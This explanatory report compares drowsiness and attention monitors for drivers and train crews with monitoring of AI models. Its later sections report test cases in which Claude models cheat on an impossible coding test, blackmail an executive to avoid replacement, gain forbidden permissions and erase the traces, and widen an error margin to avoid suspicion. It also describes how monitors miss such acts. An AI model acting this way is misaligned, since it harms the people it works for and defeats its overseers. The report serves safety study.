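A designer can also show drivers their drowsiness continuously, which avoids having to choose a single moment to warn them. Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, tested a gauge that turned from green to amber to red as PERCLOS rose. High or sustained drowsiness could also set off a tone, followed by either a voice warning or a buzzer and a peppermint scent. After a normal night's work, 16 truck drivers drove a simulator for four hours with this feedback and, on another occasion, without it.

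With the feedback, the drivers had lower PERCLOS scores, steered more steadily and moved around more in their seats. The steadier steering suggests that they were more alert, rather than just forcing their eyes open to lower their scores. In the report's own timing analysis, the extra movements did not cluster around the signals, so the gauge seems to have encouraged a general effort to stay awake. This conflicts with the report's abstract, which states that drivers anticipated the alarms and roused themselves in time.

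None of the drivers stopped to rest when the gauge showed high drowsiness. But the study did not allow naps or caffeine, so stopping would have helped them little, and the result can't show what they would do on a real road.

Drivers may not want a device that tells them to stop. In *Identification of an "Appropriate" Drowsy Driver Detection Interface for Commercial Vehicle Operations*, Ayoob, Steinfeld and Grace describe workshops in which truck drivers and design experts discussed a drowsiness monitor. The drivers saw it as being like an alarm clock, whereas researchers in the field wanted a device that would encourage drivers to rest. The design experts worried that people would use the monitor to drive "one more mile", and the drivers conceded that someone could misuse it to work longer hours.

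### Why a warning wears off

The need for sleep grows with time awake, and the body clock adds to it at night. A noise or jolt briefly raises arousal, which can counteract the effects of sleepiness on attention and steering. Watling and colleagues suggest that this arousal masks sleepiness without reducing it. When the arousal fades, the driver's need for sleep is slightly greater than before because they have been awake longer.

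*Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) shows how brief the effect can be. Eleven people steered a simulated car that kept drifting out of its lane. The computer played a tone in a random half of the cases where someone took more than three times as long as usual to respond. The researchers then timed the person's response to the next drift, about ten seconds later. People responded reasonably quickly after 125 of the 155 tones. After the other 30 (19%), they steered back but again took more than three times as long as usual to respond to the next drift.

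The researchers also recorded brain rhythms that strengthen as people get drowsy. After a tone that worked, these rhythms stayed weak for about 40 seconds. After a tone that failed, or no tone, they returned to the drowsy level within 5 to 15 seconds. The effect of a successful tone may last less than 40 seconds, because the difference from no tone was statistically significant only until about 20 seconds after the car began to drift.

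Those tones sounded only after the driver had steered slowly, which could be too late on a real road. So Wang and colleagues built a headset that sounded a tone when one brain rhythm doubled in strength, and repeated it until the rhythm weakened again. In a test on three other men, 60 of 63 warnings worked by the same standard. Three people are too few to show that this system is better, but checking for recovery is a sensible precaution, since a driver can silence an alarm without being fully awake.

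The effect of a stronger jolt lasts longer, but still only minutes. *The alerting effect of hitting a rumble strip* (2008) is the original analysis of the shift-worker experiment that Watling and colleagues later revisited. Hitting a strip reduced most signs of sleepiness, but those signs had returned five minutes later. The experiment tested four strip designs, some much louder than others, and the design made essentially no difference.

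Repeated jolts did not keep the drivers awake either. Watling and colleagues looked at the 24 people who hit a strip at least five times. On average, the first hit came after 20 minutes, the second 10 minutes later, and the next three at intervals of about 5 minutes. A combined score of brain and eye signs fell after the first hit but did not fall significantly after any of the others.

Lane-keeping, however, improved on average across all five hits. Part of that improvement probably isn't real, because the minute before a hit includes the swerve that caused it. But a jolt could also plausibly make someone steer better while leaving them just as sleepy.

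These short effects are compatible with the benefits that lasted through the four-hour drives, because a monitor can keep giving warnings and each one may help for a moment. But a driver who improves after every warning may feel able to keep driving even though his need for sleep is increasing.

### Telling the company

If drivers won't stop for an alarm, someone else might be able to make them. Ayoob and colleagues considered having the device phone a support person chosen by the driver. Trucking companies already have dispatchers who can call. Seeing Machines sells a truck camera that warns drivers with sound and vibration, along with a round-the-clock service that alerts their managers. Its *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) promotes the service by summarising a study by Fitzharris and colleagues (2017).

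Fitzharris and colleagues analysed records from an Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015. At first the camera recorded silently, and later it also sounded an alarm in the cab. In the last period, the company also received immediate reports of drowsy drivers. Staff at Seeing Machines watched a three-second video of each detection and confirmed it as a fatigue event only if the driver's eyes had closed for at least 1.5 seconds. The cab alarm sounded before this check, so drivers heard false alarms that were never reported to the company.

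| | Silent | Cab alarm | Cab alarm and company told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving | 56 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Reduction from the silent period, after statistical adjustment | – | 66% | 94% |

Telling the company as well was associated with a further 83% drop in the rate of fatigue events, compared with cab alarms alone. The first event of a trip also tended to come later.

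Seeing Machines, which had a clear interest in the result, funded the study and supplied the data, and its staff decided which events counted. Co-author Michael Lenné had joined the company in 2014 as its chief scientific officer for human factors. Fitzharris did the statistical analysis under a research contract with Monash University. The study discloses all this, but its large effects need an independent test.

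The Australian study's design leaves other explanations open too. It only compared one period with the next, while the company was introducing advice on fatigue and perhaps making other changes. The American truck trial had a control group and found no drop in valid alerts when the alarm came on. Only 16 of the Australian study's 342 trucks were in the silent period, though among those 16 alone the reductions were slightly larger, at 69% and 97%.

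The researchers also did not know who was driving or what happened after the company heard about an event. A manager could recommend a break or send a replacement driver, and the company could use the records to counsel drivers and change their shifts. These measures would reduce the sleepiness itself. But drivers may have fought harder to keep their eyes open because their employer was watching, and some may have worn sunglasses that blocked the camera. The study had no crash data to help separate these explanations.

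Lenné and Fitzharris (2016), in *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, had earlier studied 49 trucks in South Africa. Fatigue events fell by 93%, but drivers and employers began receiving alerts at the same time, so the study could not separate the effect of alerting drivers from that of alerting employers. We can learn little from either study about private drivers, who have no dispatcher.

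### Buying time and removing the cause in AI systems

Developers of AI monitors should distinguish responses that temporarily prevent harm from those that remove its cause. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction to send private files to a stranger. Blocking the agent's next action prevents one harmful step, but the instruction remains in the agent's working text and may mislead it again. Restarting the task without that page removes the cause. If the harmful behavior comes from training, the developer may have to retrain or replace the model.

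The two responses also need separate measurements. A developer can count the harmful actions that blocks prevent and check how often the same agent triggers the monitor again. If alarms keep returning, the blocks may be working while the underlying problem remains, just as drivers can leave their lane less often without getting more rest.

It is often easier to gain time to respond with an AI agent than with a car, because an operator can usually pause an agent at any point, while a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash. A late alarm is therefore less of a problem for an agent, provided it comes before an irreversible action such as a payment. Cascades such as Google DeepMind's also respond in stages, much like a staged warning to a driver.

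The other lesson is to consider alerting someone other than the impaired party. Auto mode in Claude Code applies a similar idea, since it does not rely only on warning the agent. The fleet study is encouraging, but it does not prove that alerting a third party will help. Most of Anthropic's testers, who saw many routine prompts, missed the dangerous command. The freight company, by contrast, was alerted only to events that a person had confirmed, about one per 770 hours of driving by the last period, and it had the authority to take a driver off the road.

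## Signs of desperation inside Claude as an early warning

An early warning needs a signal that changes before the harm occurs. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a possible one. The Anthropic researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that match emotion concepts such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as Claude kept failing at a task. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, Claude cheated more often.

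The study explicitly does not claim that Claude feels desperate, or feels anything at all, and neither does *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers. The researchers think the patterns come from learning to predict human writing, since a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. Claude then appears to use the same patterns when it plays the part of an AI assistant.

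### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and similar states, including "sleepy", "tired" and "worn out". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the word or its synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

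The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average to get that emotion's vector, a list with one number for each activation. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

Suppose a model had only two activations and there were three emotions. The averages are 5 and 1 for desperate stories, 2 and 4 for calm ones, and 2 and 1 for happy ones, so the overall average is 3 and 2. Subtracting it gives:

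- "Desperate" vector: (5 − 3, 1 − 2) = (2, −1)
- "Calm" vector: (2 − 3, 4 − 2) = (−1, 2)

If a new text has activations of 4 and 1, its score is (4 × 2) + (1 × −1) = 7 for "desperate" and (4 × −1) + (1 × 2) = −2 for "calm". A linear probe calculates the same weighted sum, but nobody trained the "desperate" vector to predict cheating.

To check that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words, the researchers varied the dose in a message from a user who reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the number. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell.

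### A test that no honest answer could pass

In one coding task, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One test required the function to add 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function for this is highly optimised, but in one run it took about five times that long.

It was possible to cheat because the numbers in each test list went up in equal steps, and a formula gives the sum of such a list without adding the numbers one by one. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, the sum is 4 ÷ 2 × (2 + 8) = 20. A function that relies on this formula passes the tests but gives wrong answers for many other lists.

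In the run the researchers followed, the "desperate" score stayed low during Claude's first attempt. It rose after the first failure and again with later ones, and peaked as Claude worked out the shortcut. The score fell once the shortcut passed the tests, except for a partial rebound while Claude checked the result.

One run can't show whether the pattern contributed to the cheating or merely accompanied it. To find out, the researchers used steering: they added a vector to the model's activations while it ran. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% of the activations' typical overall size. Subtracting the vector steers the model away from the emotion.

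The researchers steered Claude on the list task and in a blackmail test. In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the list task |
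|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being tested that it didn't blackmail anyone in this scenario.

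When the researchers steered Claude away from "calm", its writing was often agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But in their example of Claude cheating while steered toward "desperate", the text showed no clear emotion. A monitor that searched the text for agitation would have missed this case, though one that examined the code could have found the shortcut.

Different negative emotions had different effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it. A little anger also increased it, but strong anger led Claude to expose the affair to the whole company, which did not count as blackmail.

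### From a signal to an alarm

Steering is good evidence that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it would make a good alarm. In the PERCLOS study, researchers kept people awake and checked whether eyelid closure tracked their lapses in attention. Steering is more like holding a driver's eyelids shut. The car would soon leave its lane, but that wouldn't show how often ordinary drooping comes before a lane departure.

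Some evidence comes from unsteered runs, in which the researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores, even before Claude began its answer. Six prompts are very few, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the correlation was imperfect.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors as real-time monitors, but they report no alarm threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate. The list task shows why these figures matter. Every run faces the same impossible test, so the "desperate" score may rise in most of them, yet only 30% of unsteered runs end in cheating. If the score crossed the threshold in all of those runs, 70% of alarms would be false. The monitor could do better if the score rose further in runs that ended in cheating, but the study doesn't report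 that comparison.

Other people's distress could also cause false alarms, because the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text. In one blackmail run, the "desperate" score jumped when Claude read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret. A service that advises people facing eviction could set off such an alarm repeatedly. Scoring only what Claude writes would help, but its fiction and sympathetic replies could still cause false alarms.

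The scores follow whichever emotion is most relevant to the text Claude is processing or about to write, so they can switch to a fictional character's emotions and back. They do not seem to measure a lasting mood either. By contrast, a driver who has been awake all night stays sleepy whatever is on the radio. The researchers suggest that Claude may re-create an emotion pattern by looking back at earlier text, and they can't rule out a lasting state that their method missed.

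*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, adds that the vectors change Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. Drowsiness can serve as a general warning because it impairs so much of what a driver has to do, so this difference is a reason for caution about using one vector to warn of many kinds of failure.

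### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic has already used related signals to review training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes monitoring the model's activations in samples from its training. The monitor used "features", components that a second neural network finds in the activations and that often match a recognisable concept. Anthropic chose features related to cheating, deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, among others.

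For each feature, the monitor flagged transcripts whose highest score fell in the top 1% of a comparison set. Even if the training had contained nothing unusual, the monitor would have flagged about 1% of transcripts for each feature, and about 40% across 50 unrelated features. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the worst of the rest. A false alarm took some reviewing time but did not interrupt anyone's work.

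In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded. In another, it had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a fault in the training task. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active while it planned this. This flag revealed a badly built task as well as questionable behaviour. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix such tasks. It never used the feature scores directly as a reward or penalty.

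Anthropic also used emotion vectors to study long runs of failed attempts. In one case, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output. It tried 847 times, using increasingly strange workarounds. The "frustrated" score peaked early, while the "desperate" score rose gradually. The chart averages these scores over 2,000 tokens, so it hides brief jumps.

One weakness of the signal is that it can fall before the model gives a wrong answer. On an impossible proof task, the "desperate" score rose while the model tried to prove the general claim, then dropped when it settled for a trivial special case. By the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" were rising as the model confidently presented a wrong proof.

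### Harm without desperation

A desperation alarm could miss other kinds of harm. Anthropic studied cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. Compared with similar moments when the model stopped to think, these actions tended to follow higher scores for positive emotions and lower scores for negative ones.

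Steering had matching effects. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" led to less deliberation and more destructive actions, while steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion patterns push the model to act immediately. If so, calming a model to stop it from cheating could make it more careless with a database.

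*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different explanation. The model may represent the situation it is in, such as having few options left or being watched. People describe many situations in emotional language, so the emotion vectors would pick up part of that representation and miss the rest. The "desperate" score would then fall when Claude finds a shortcut because Claude is no longer stuck.

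Peiris is most concerned about deliberate concealment. The system card describes two such episodes, both from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and designed its method to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to a problem, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but Anthropic did not report the emotion scores. Peiris proposes measuring them. If they stayed flat while the other features were strong, a monitor based on emotions would miss the behaviour developers most need to detect.

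Peiris wrongly writes that steering towards "desperate" changed Claude's tone but not its behaviour. In the study, cheating on the list task rose from 30% to 100% while the example text stayed composed. Peiris's warning about blind spots doesn't depend on that mistake. It also matters little to an operator whether the vector measures desperation or being stuck, as long as it rises before cheating. Operators can address the blind spots by monitoring concealment and risky actions separately, as Anthropic's features already do.

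### Correcting the activations

An operator who gets an alarm could have someone examine the output more closely or stop the task. Sofroniew and colleagues also mention calming the model's internal state directly, which has no real equivalent in a car.

Besides the risk of destructive actions, steering can have side effects in ordinary conversation. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to give in to users who were wrong, and steering it away from them made it harsher. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, but with strong "loving" steering, it encouraged them.

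*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tests a correction that acts only when a score gets too low. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, from editor to ghost. They defined the axis as the average difference in activations between the ordinary assistant and the other characters, so a falling score on it means the model is drifting out of its usual role. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. As with the emotion vectors, the score depended mostly on the latest message.

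The further a model had drifted from the assistant after one message, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone could not separate good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The correction, called activation capping, sets a minimum score:

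new activations = old activations − axis × min(score − minimum, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 2 and the axis has length 1. A score of 3 needs no correction, because min(3 − 2, 0) = 0. For a score of 0.5, min(0.5 − 2, 0) = −1.5, so the method adds 1.5 times the axis and raises the score to 2.

The researchers set the minimum close to the assistant's average score, so perhaps half of its ordinary responses would get some correction. Anthropic calls this a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. The frequent correction is tolerable because the method adds only the shortfall, so a response just below the minimum hardly changes. A drowsiness alarm, by contrast, is equally loud whether the driver is slightly or far above the threshold.

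Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when prompts assigned the model a harmful persona. Between 65% and 89% of these attacks had worked before, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed. Capping did not lower the model's overall performance on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence, but none of them measured fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its usual role. The researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests that produced these results, so new prompts might give a less favourable result.

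In two simulated conversations, capping also stopped one model from encouraging a user's delusions and another from encouraging self-harm. Capping therefore looks promising against drift, but nobody has shown that a similar minimum on "calm" would safely prevent cheating.

### How often an intervention has to be right

A correction can do harm when nothing was wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured that harm in four fairly small open models. The models solved math problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. These statements were almost useless as a monitor, because the models' average confidence in their work so far was still between 95% and 99.9% at the first mistake in a solution.

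Theron then cut solutions off at the first mistake, replaced the stated confidence with 10% or 95%, and had the models continue. They reached the right answer more often when the confidence was set to 10%. But setting it to 10% after a sound step made them more likely to abandon good work and get the answer wrong.

An intervention helps on average if its precision is above a break-even point:

break-even precision = loss at sound steps ÷ (gain at mistakes + loss at sound steps)

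For Llama, the tag raised the share of right answers by 10.2 percentage points after a mistake and lowered it by 13.0 points after a sound step. The tag therefore helps on balance only if its precision is above 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%.

| Model | Gain at mistakes (points) | Loss at sound steps (points) | Break-even precision | Break-even if also told to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% | 28% |
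| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% | 21% |

Suppose 5% of the steps checked contain a mistake, and a monitor catches 90% of those mistakes but also flags 5% of the correct steps. About 49% of its alarms would be correct. Adding the tag after each alarm would improve Qwen's and Phi-4's results but make Llama's and Mistral's worse. A developer therefore can't choose a threshold from the monitor's accuracy alone, because false alarms harm some models more than others.

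The break-even figures are probably too low for some models. Theron compared the 10% tag with a 95% tag, but the real alternative is to leave the model's own statement unchanged. Llama recovered from 13.4% of its mistakes with its own statement and 20.8% with the 10% tag, a gain of only 7.4 points. If the loss at sound steps stayed the same, Llama's break-even precision would be about 64%.

Theron also overstates the harm from false alarms by counting every interrupted solution as lost. At a false alarm rate of 5% per step, that would be 23% of solutions after five sound steps. But even in the worst case the study measured, one false alarm lowered the share of right answers by 22.8 points, so the average loss would be closer to 5 points.

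### When to act on the signal

Staged warnings would also work well here. A rising "desperate" score could first trigger a closer check of Claude's work. Stopping the task or correcting the activations should require stronger evidence, such as code that recognises the test data. Stopping early loses little if the task is impossible, since no honest attempt can succeed, but it could end an attempt that was about to work if the task is only hard.

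Less evidence supports correcting a model early. Theron placed the tags exactly at the mistake and did not test them a few steps sooner. Claude's "desperate" score can rise while its work is still honest and correct, so an early correction might resemble Theron's false alarms more than the well-timed ones.

Claude's difficulty may disappear once someone repairs the broken tool or removes the impossible test, so checking the task is the closest equivalent to sending a drowsy driver to bed. Steering the activations toward calm might prevent the cheating, but the test would still be impossible.

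The experimental headset for drivers repeated its tone until a brain rhythm showed that the person was alert again. An alarm based on Claude's "desperate" score should not end the same way. In the list task, the score fell because the cheating had worked, so an alarm that stopped when the score returned to normal could go quiet just as Claude was handing over the bad code. The alarm should stay on until another monitor or a person has checked the result.

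## Attention checks passed without attention in trains and Teslas

Some monitors treat a person as alert if they perform a certain action, without measuring their state. The alerter in a locomotive is one example. *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a safety advisory from the US Federal Railroad Administration, explains that a timer runs while the driver leaves the controls alone. When the timer runs out, an alarm sounds in the cab. If the driver still does nothing, the alerter cuts the power and applies the brakes.

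Drivers can reset the timer with a button, but ordinary driving also resets it, including use of the throttle, brakes, horn and bell (US Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The timer's interval depends on speed. On one American locomotive it was 53 seconds at 45 miles an hour, long enough for a train to travel about two-thirds of a mile. Below 20 miles an hour, the interval is about two minutes, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.229.140 Alerters*.

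An alerter should work well when a driver collapses, because an unconscious person can't press a button. It may also help tired crews. After an accident at North Anding, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the lack of an alerter was a contributing factor, since one might have made the crew more attentive. But in three other collisions the alerter never stopped the train, even though the crews were not responding to the signals.

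### Acknowledging the alarm and missing the signals

In 1997 two freight trains collided in New South Wales, Australia. One crew had passed stop signals but kept acknowledging the alerter, a device meant to check their vigilance, until a crash was inevitable. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) examined the device on similar locomotives. A crew member had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds, or a light flashed, a bell rang and the brakes came on.

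Haworth and colleagues concluded that crews could do this largely without conscious attention. At one press a minute, a driver makes 480 presses in an eight-hour shift, so the action becomes well practised. The researchers recommended improvements, but expected them only to make a similar crash less likely.

At Macdona, Texas, the engineer (train driver) did not even need to press the button. Early on 28 June 2004, his freight train ran past a stop signal and hit another train that was leaving the main line. A tank car broke open, and three people died from breathing chlorine. The NTSB's *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MHOTU-23 With BNSF Railway Company* (2006) reconstructs the last minutes before the collision from the locomotive's recorder.

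| Time | Signal | What the engineer did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:57:25 | Flashing yellow: be ready to stop at the second signal | Passed it at 22 mph, then opened the throttle |
| 5:00:55 | Steady yellow: slow to 30 mph and be ready to stop at the next signal | Passed it at 46 mph and eased the throttle slightly |
| Next two minutes | – | Sounded the horn three times |
| 5:02:52 | – | Eased the throttle again, at 44 mph |
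| 5:03:17 | Red: stop | Hit the other train without braking |

The throttle and horn movements kept the alerter from sounding. The NTSB concluded that the engineer had probably lapsed briefly into sleep early in the trip and then sunk deeper into it. It described his control movements as "nearly reflexive" actions that took little thought, whereas interpreting a signal took more thought than he could manage. He later testified that he habitually sounded the horn three times on leaving that curve. But he did not dim his headlight for the train beside him, though the rules required it, so he was probably unaware of the train.

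The engineer remembered nothing of the trip before the collision, so the NTSB had to infer that he was asleep. The evidence for this is strong, but the alerter's timer could not register any of it. In the previous 31 hours he had spent only about an hour and a half in bed, plus some napping on a sofa, and he did not respond to three signals in a row or to the other train.

### A horn that kept the alerter quiet

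Two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, killing both crew members of the southbound train. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015) describes the horn sequencer on that train's locomotive. One push of a pedal started the pattern required at road crossings (two long blasts, a short one and a long one), and the horn repeated it until someone pushed the pedal again. Each automatic blast reset the alerter as if the engineer had sounded the horn by hand.

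The engineer started the horn sequencer just under five minutes before the collision, and it ran for four minutes and six seconds. During that time he moved the throttle once and took no action after a yellow signal. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's advisory, if the sequencer had not been running, the alerter could have sounded in two periods and braked the train if he did not respond. When he switched the horn off, 44 seconds remained before the collision, but the alerter needed 53.

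The regulator could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the crash. The collision had destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, so investigators relied on the recorder from the locomotive behind it and could not rule out that the engineer had also been pressing the reset button.

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concludes that both men had fallen asleep, partly because the engineer had poorly treated sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* judged fatigue "not probable" for either man, using software that drew on their work history. The NTSB's account seems more convincing, since a work history would not reveal apnea. If the engineer was asleep, he had either dozed off in the last 44 seconds or pushed the pedal by reflex, much as the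 engineer at Macdona had sounded his horn.

Union Pacific modified the 40 locomotives with this fault, and the regulator advised other railways to check theirs. Federal rules now require a direct action by the engineer, and Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01, Enforcement Guidance for requiring a manual reset* gives inspectors guidance on enforcing this. The rule deals with the fault at Hoxie, but it would have made no difference at Macdona, where the engineer worked the controls himself.

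### Checks at random times

Varying the interval between checks can make a habit harder to form. *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a confidential safety report published in 2024 by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, describes an operator that did this after two incidents on its main lines. The operator changed one class of locomotive to a random cycle of up to 65 seconds so that drivers could not answer from muscle memory.

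The person who filed the report objected that the alerter could now require a response every 25 seconds, or 144 times an hour. Each time, drivers had to look away from the track to check that the flashing light was the alerter and not another message, and they might miss a signal. The operator replied that it had consulted staff and assessed the risks. Neither side offered figures, so it isn't clear whether the change made the trains safer.

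A random interval prevents drivers from pressing in advance to a learned rhythm, but they can still learn to press whenever the light comes on. After thousands of repetitions, doing so may take very little attention.

Positive train control avoids the problem by checking the train instead of the driver. It stops a train from going past the point it has permission to reach, even if the driver is asleep, distracted or ill. The NTSB concluded that a working system would have prevented the Hoxie collision.

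### Fourteen new Autopilot users

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied a version that checked for this with a steering-wheel sensor that detected turning force. The sensor could not detect drowsiness or where the driver was looking. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring.

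If the sensor detected too little force, a small icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, without any sound. A driver who didn't respond got a tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous alarm while the car slowed down. Autopilot then became unavailable for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout. The driver could stop the sequence by turning the wheel slightly or touching a scroll button or stalk.

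The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) funded the study, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot. Over a month each, they together drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 warnings went beyond the first reminder. Sixteen ended in lockouts, 12 of them for the same driver.

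| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

First reminders therefore rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. Someone looking only at escalations would conclude that the drivers had become much more attentive. Alert fatigue would have slowed the drivers' responses, but they did not respond more slowly.

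But the video showed that drivers became less attentive around the warnings. The researchers examined each warning and the ten seconds before and after it. For first reminders, the share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. The shares spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go again after a warning did so about a second sooner.

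An escalation shows only that the driver was slow to respond. Suppose a car shows a silent reminder icon after 30 seconds without force on the wheel and escalates the warning 15 seconds later if the driver hasn't responded. In the first week, a driver reads a phone for 50 seconds, misses the icon and gets an escalated warning. In the fourth week, the same driver reads for 100 seconds but nudges the wheel two seconds after each reminder. Reminders have risen from one to three and escalations have fallen from one to none, but the time spent reading has doubled.

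Some early escalations may also have involved drivers who were paying attention. Across the month, about half of all warnings came while at least one hand was on the wheel, because a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to detect. Of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, eight began with a hand on the wheel. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent icon on the central screen, so escalations may have fallen partly because drivers learned what the sensor detects.

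Tesla required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, so a warning was correct if both hands were off. By that standard, the monitor's precision rose from 20% in the first week to 57% in the fourth, but only because the drivers were breaking the rule more often.

Escalations were more likely when drivers spent more time on other activities, and less likely when they had both hands on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the warnings change behaviour and that lockouts deter long periods of inattention. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one. But the study did not measure crashes, and it examined drivers' behaviour only around warnings, so it can't show how attentive they were over whole trips. The sample was also small, with only fourteen drivers, and they were still getting used to a new car.

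IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) also describes a companion study of Volvo's system, in which 29 volunteers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics with the system on than when they drove unassisted. Those who had the newest version, with updated reminders, did not become more distracted over the month, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that if people are taught that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel.

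### A glance of a fifth of a second

A camera can check where drivers are looking, which is a more direct sign of attention than force on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways, uses a camera mounted on the steering column. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two crashes in which drivers using BlueCruise hit stopped cars at over 70 miles an hour.

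BlueCruise raised an alarm when a driver looked away from the road for more than five consecutive seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever triggering the alarm. That driver would be watching the road 4% of the time and, at 70 miles an hour, would travel about 150 metres between glances.

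In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a driver's gaze followed a milder version of this pattern in the five seconds before he hit a stopped Honda, killing its driver:

- Central screen, 1.4 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Central screen, 1.6 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Central screen, 1.0 second
- Road, 0.2 seconds

The driver was looking at the road for one second out of five, but the monitor classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. He was apparently following directions to a charging station, and nothing suggests that he was trying to fool the camera. People naturally glance back and forth when they read a screen while driving.

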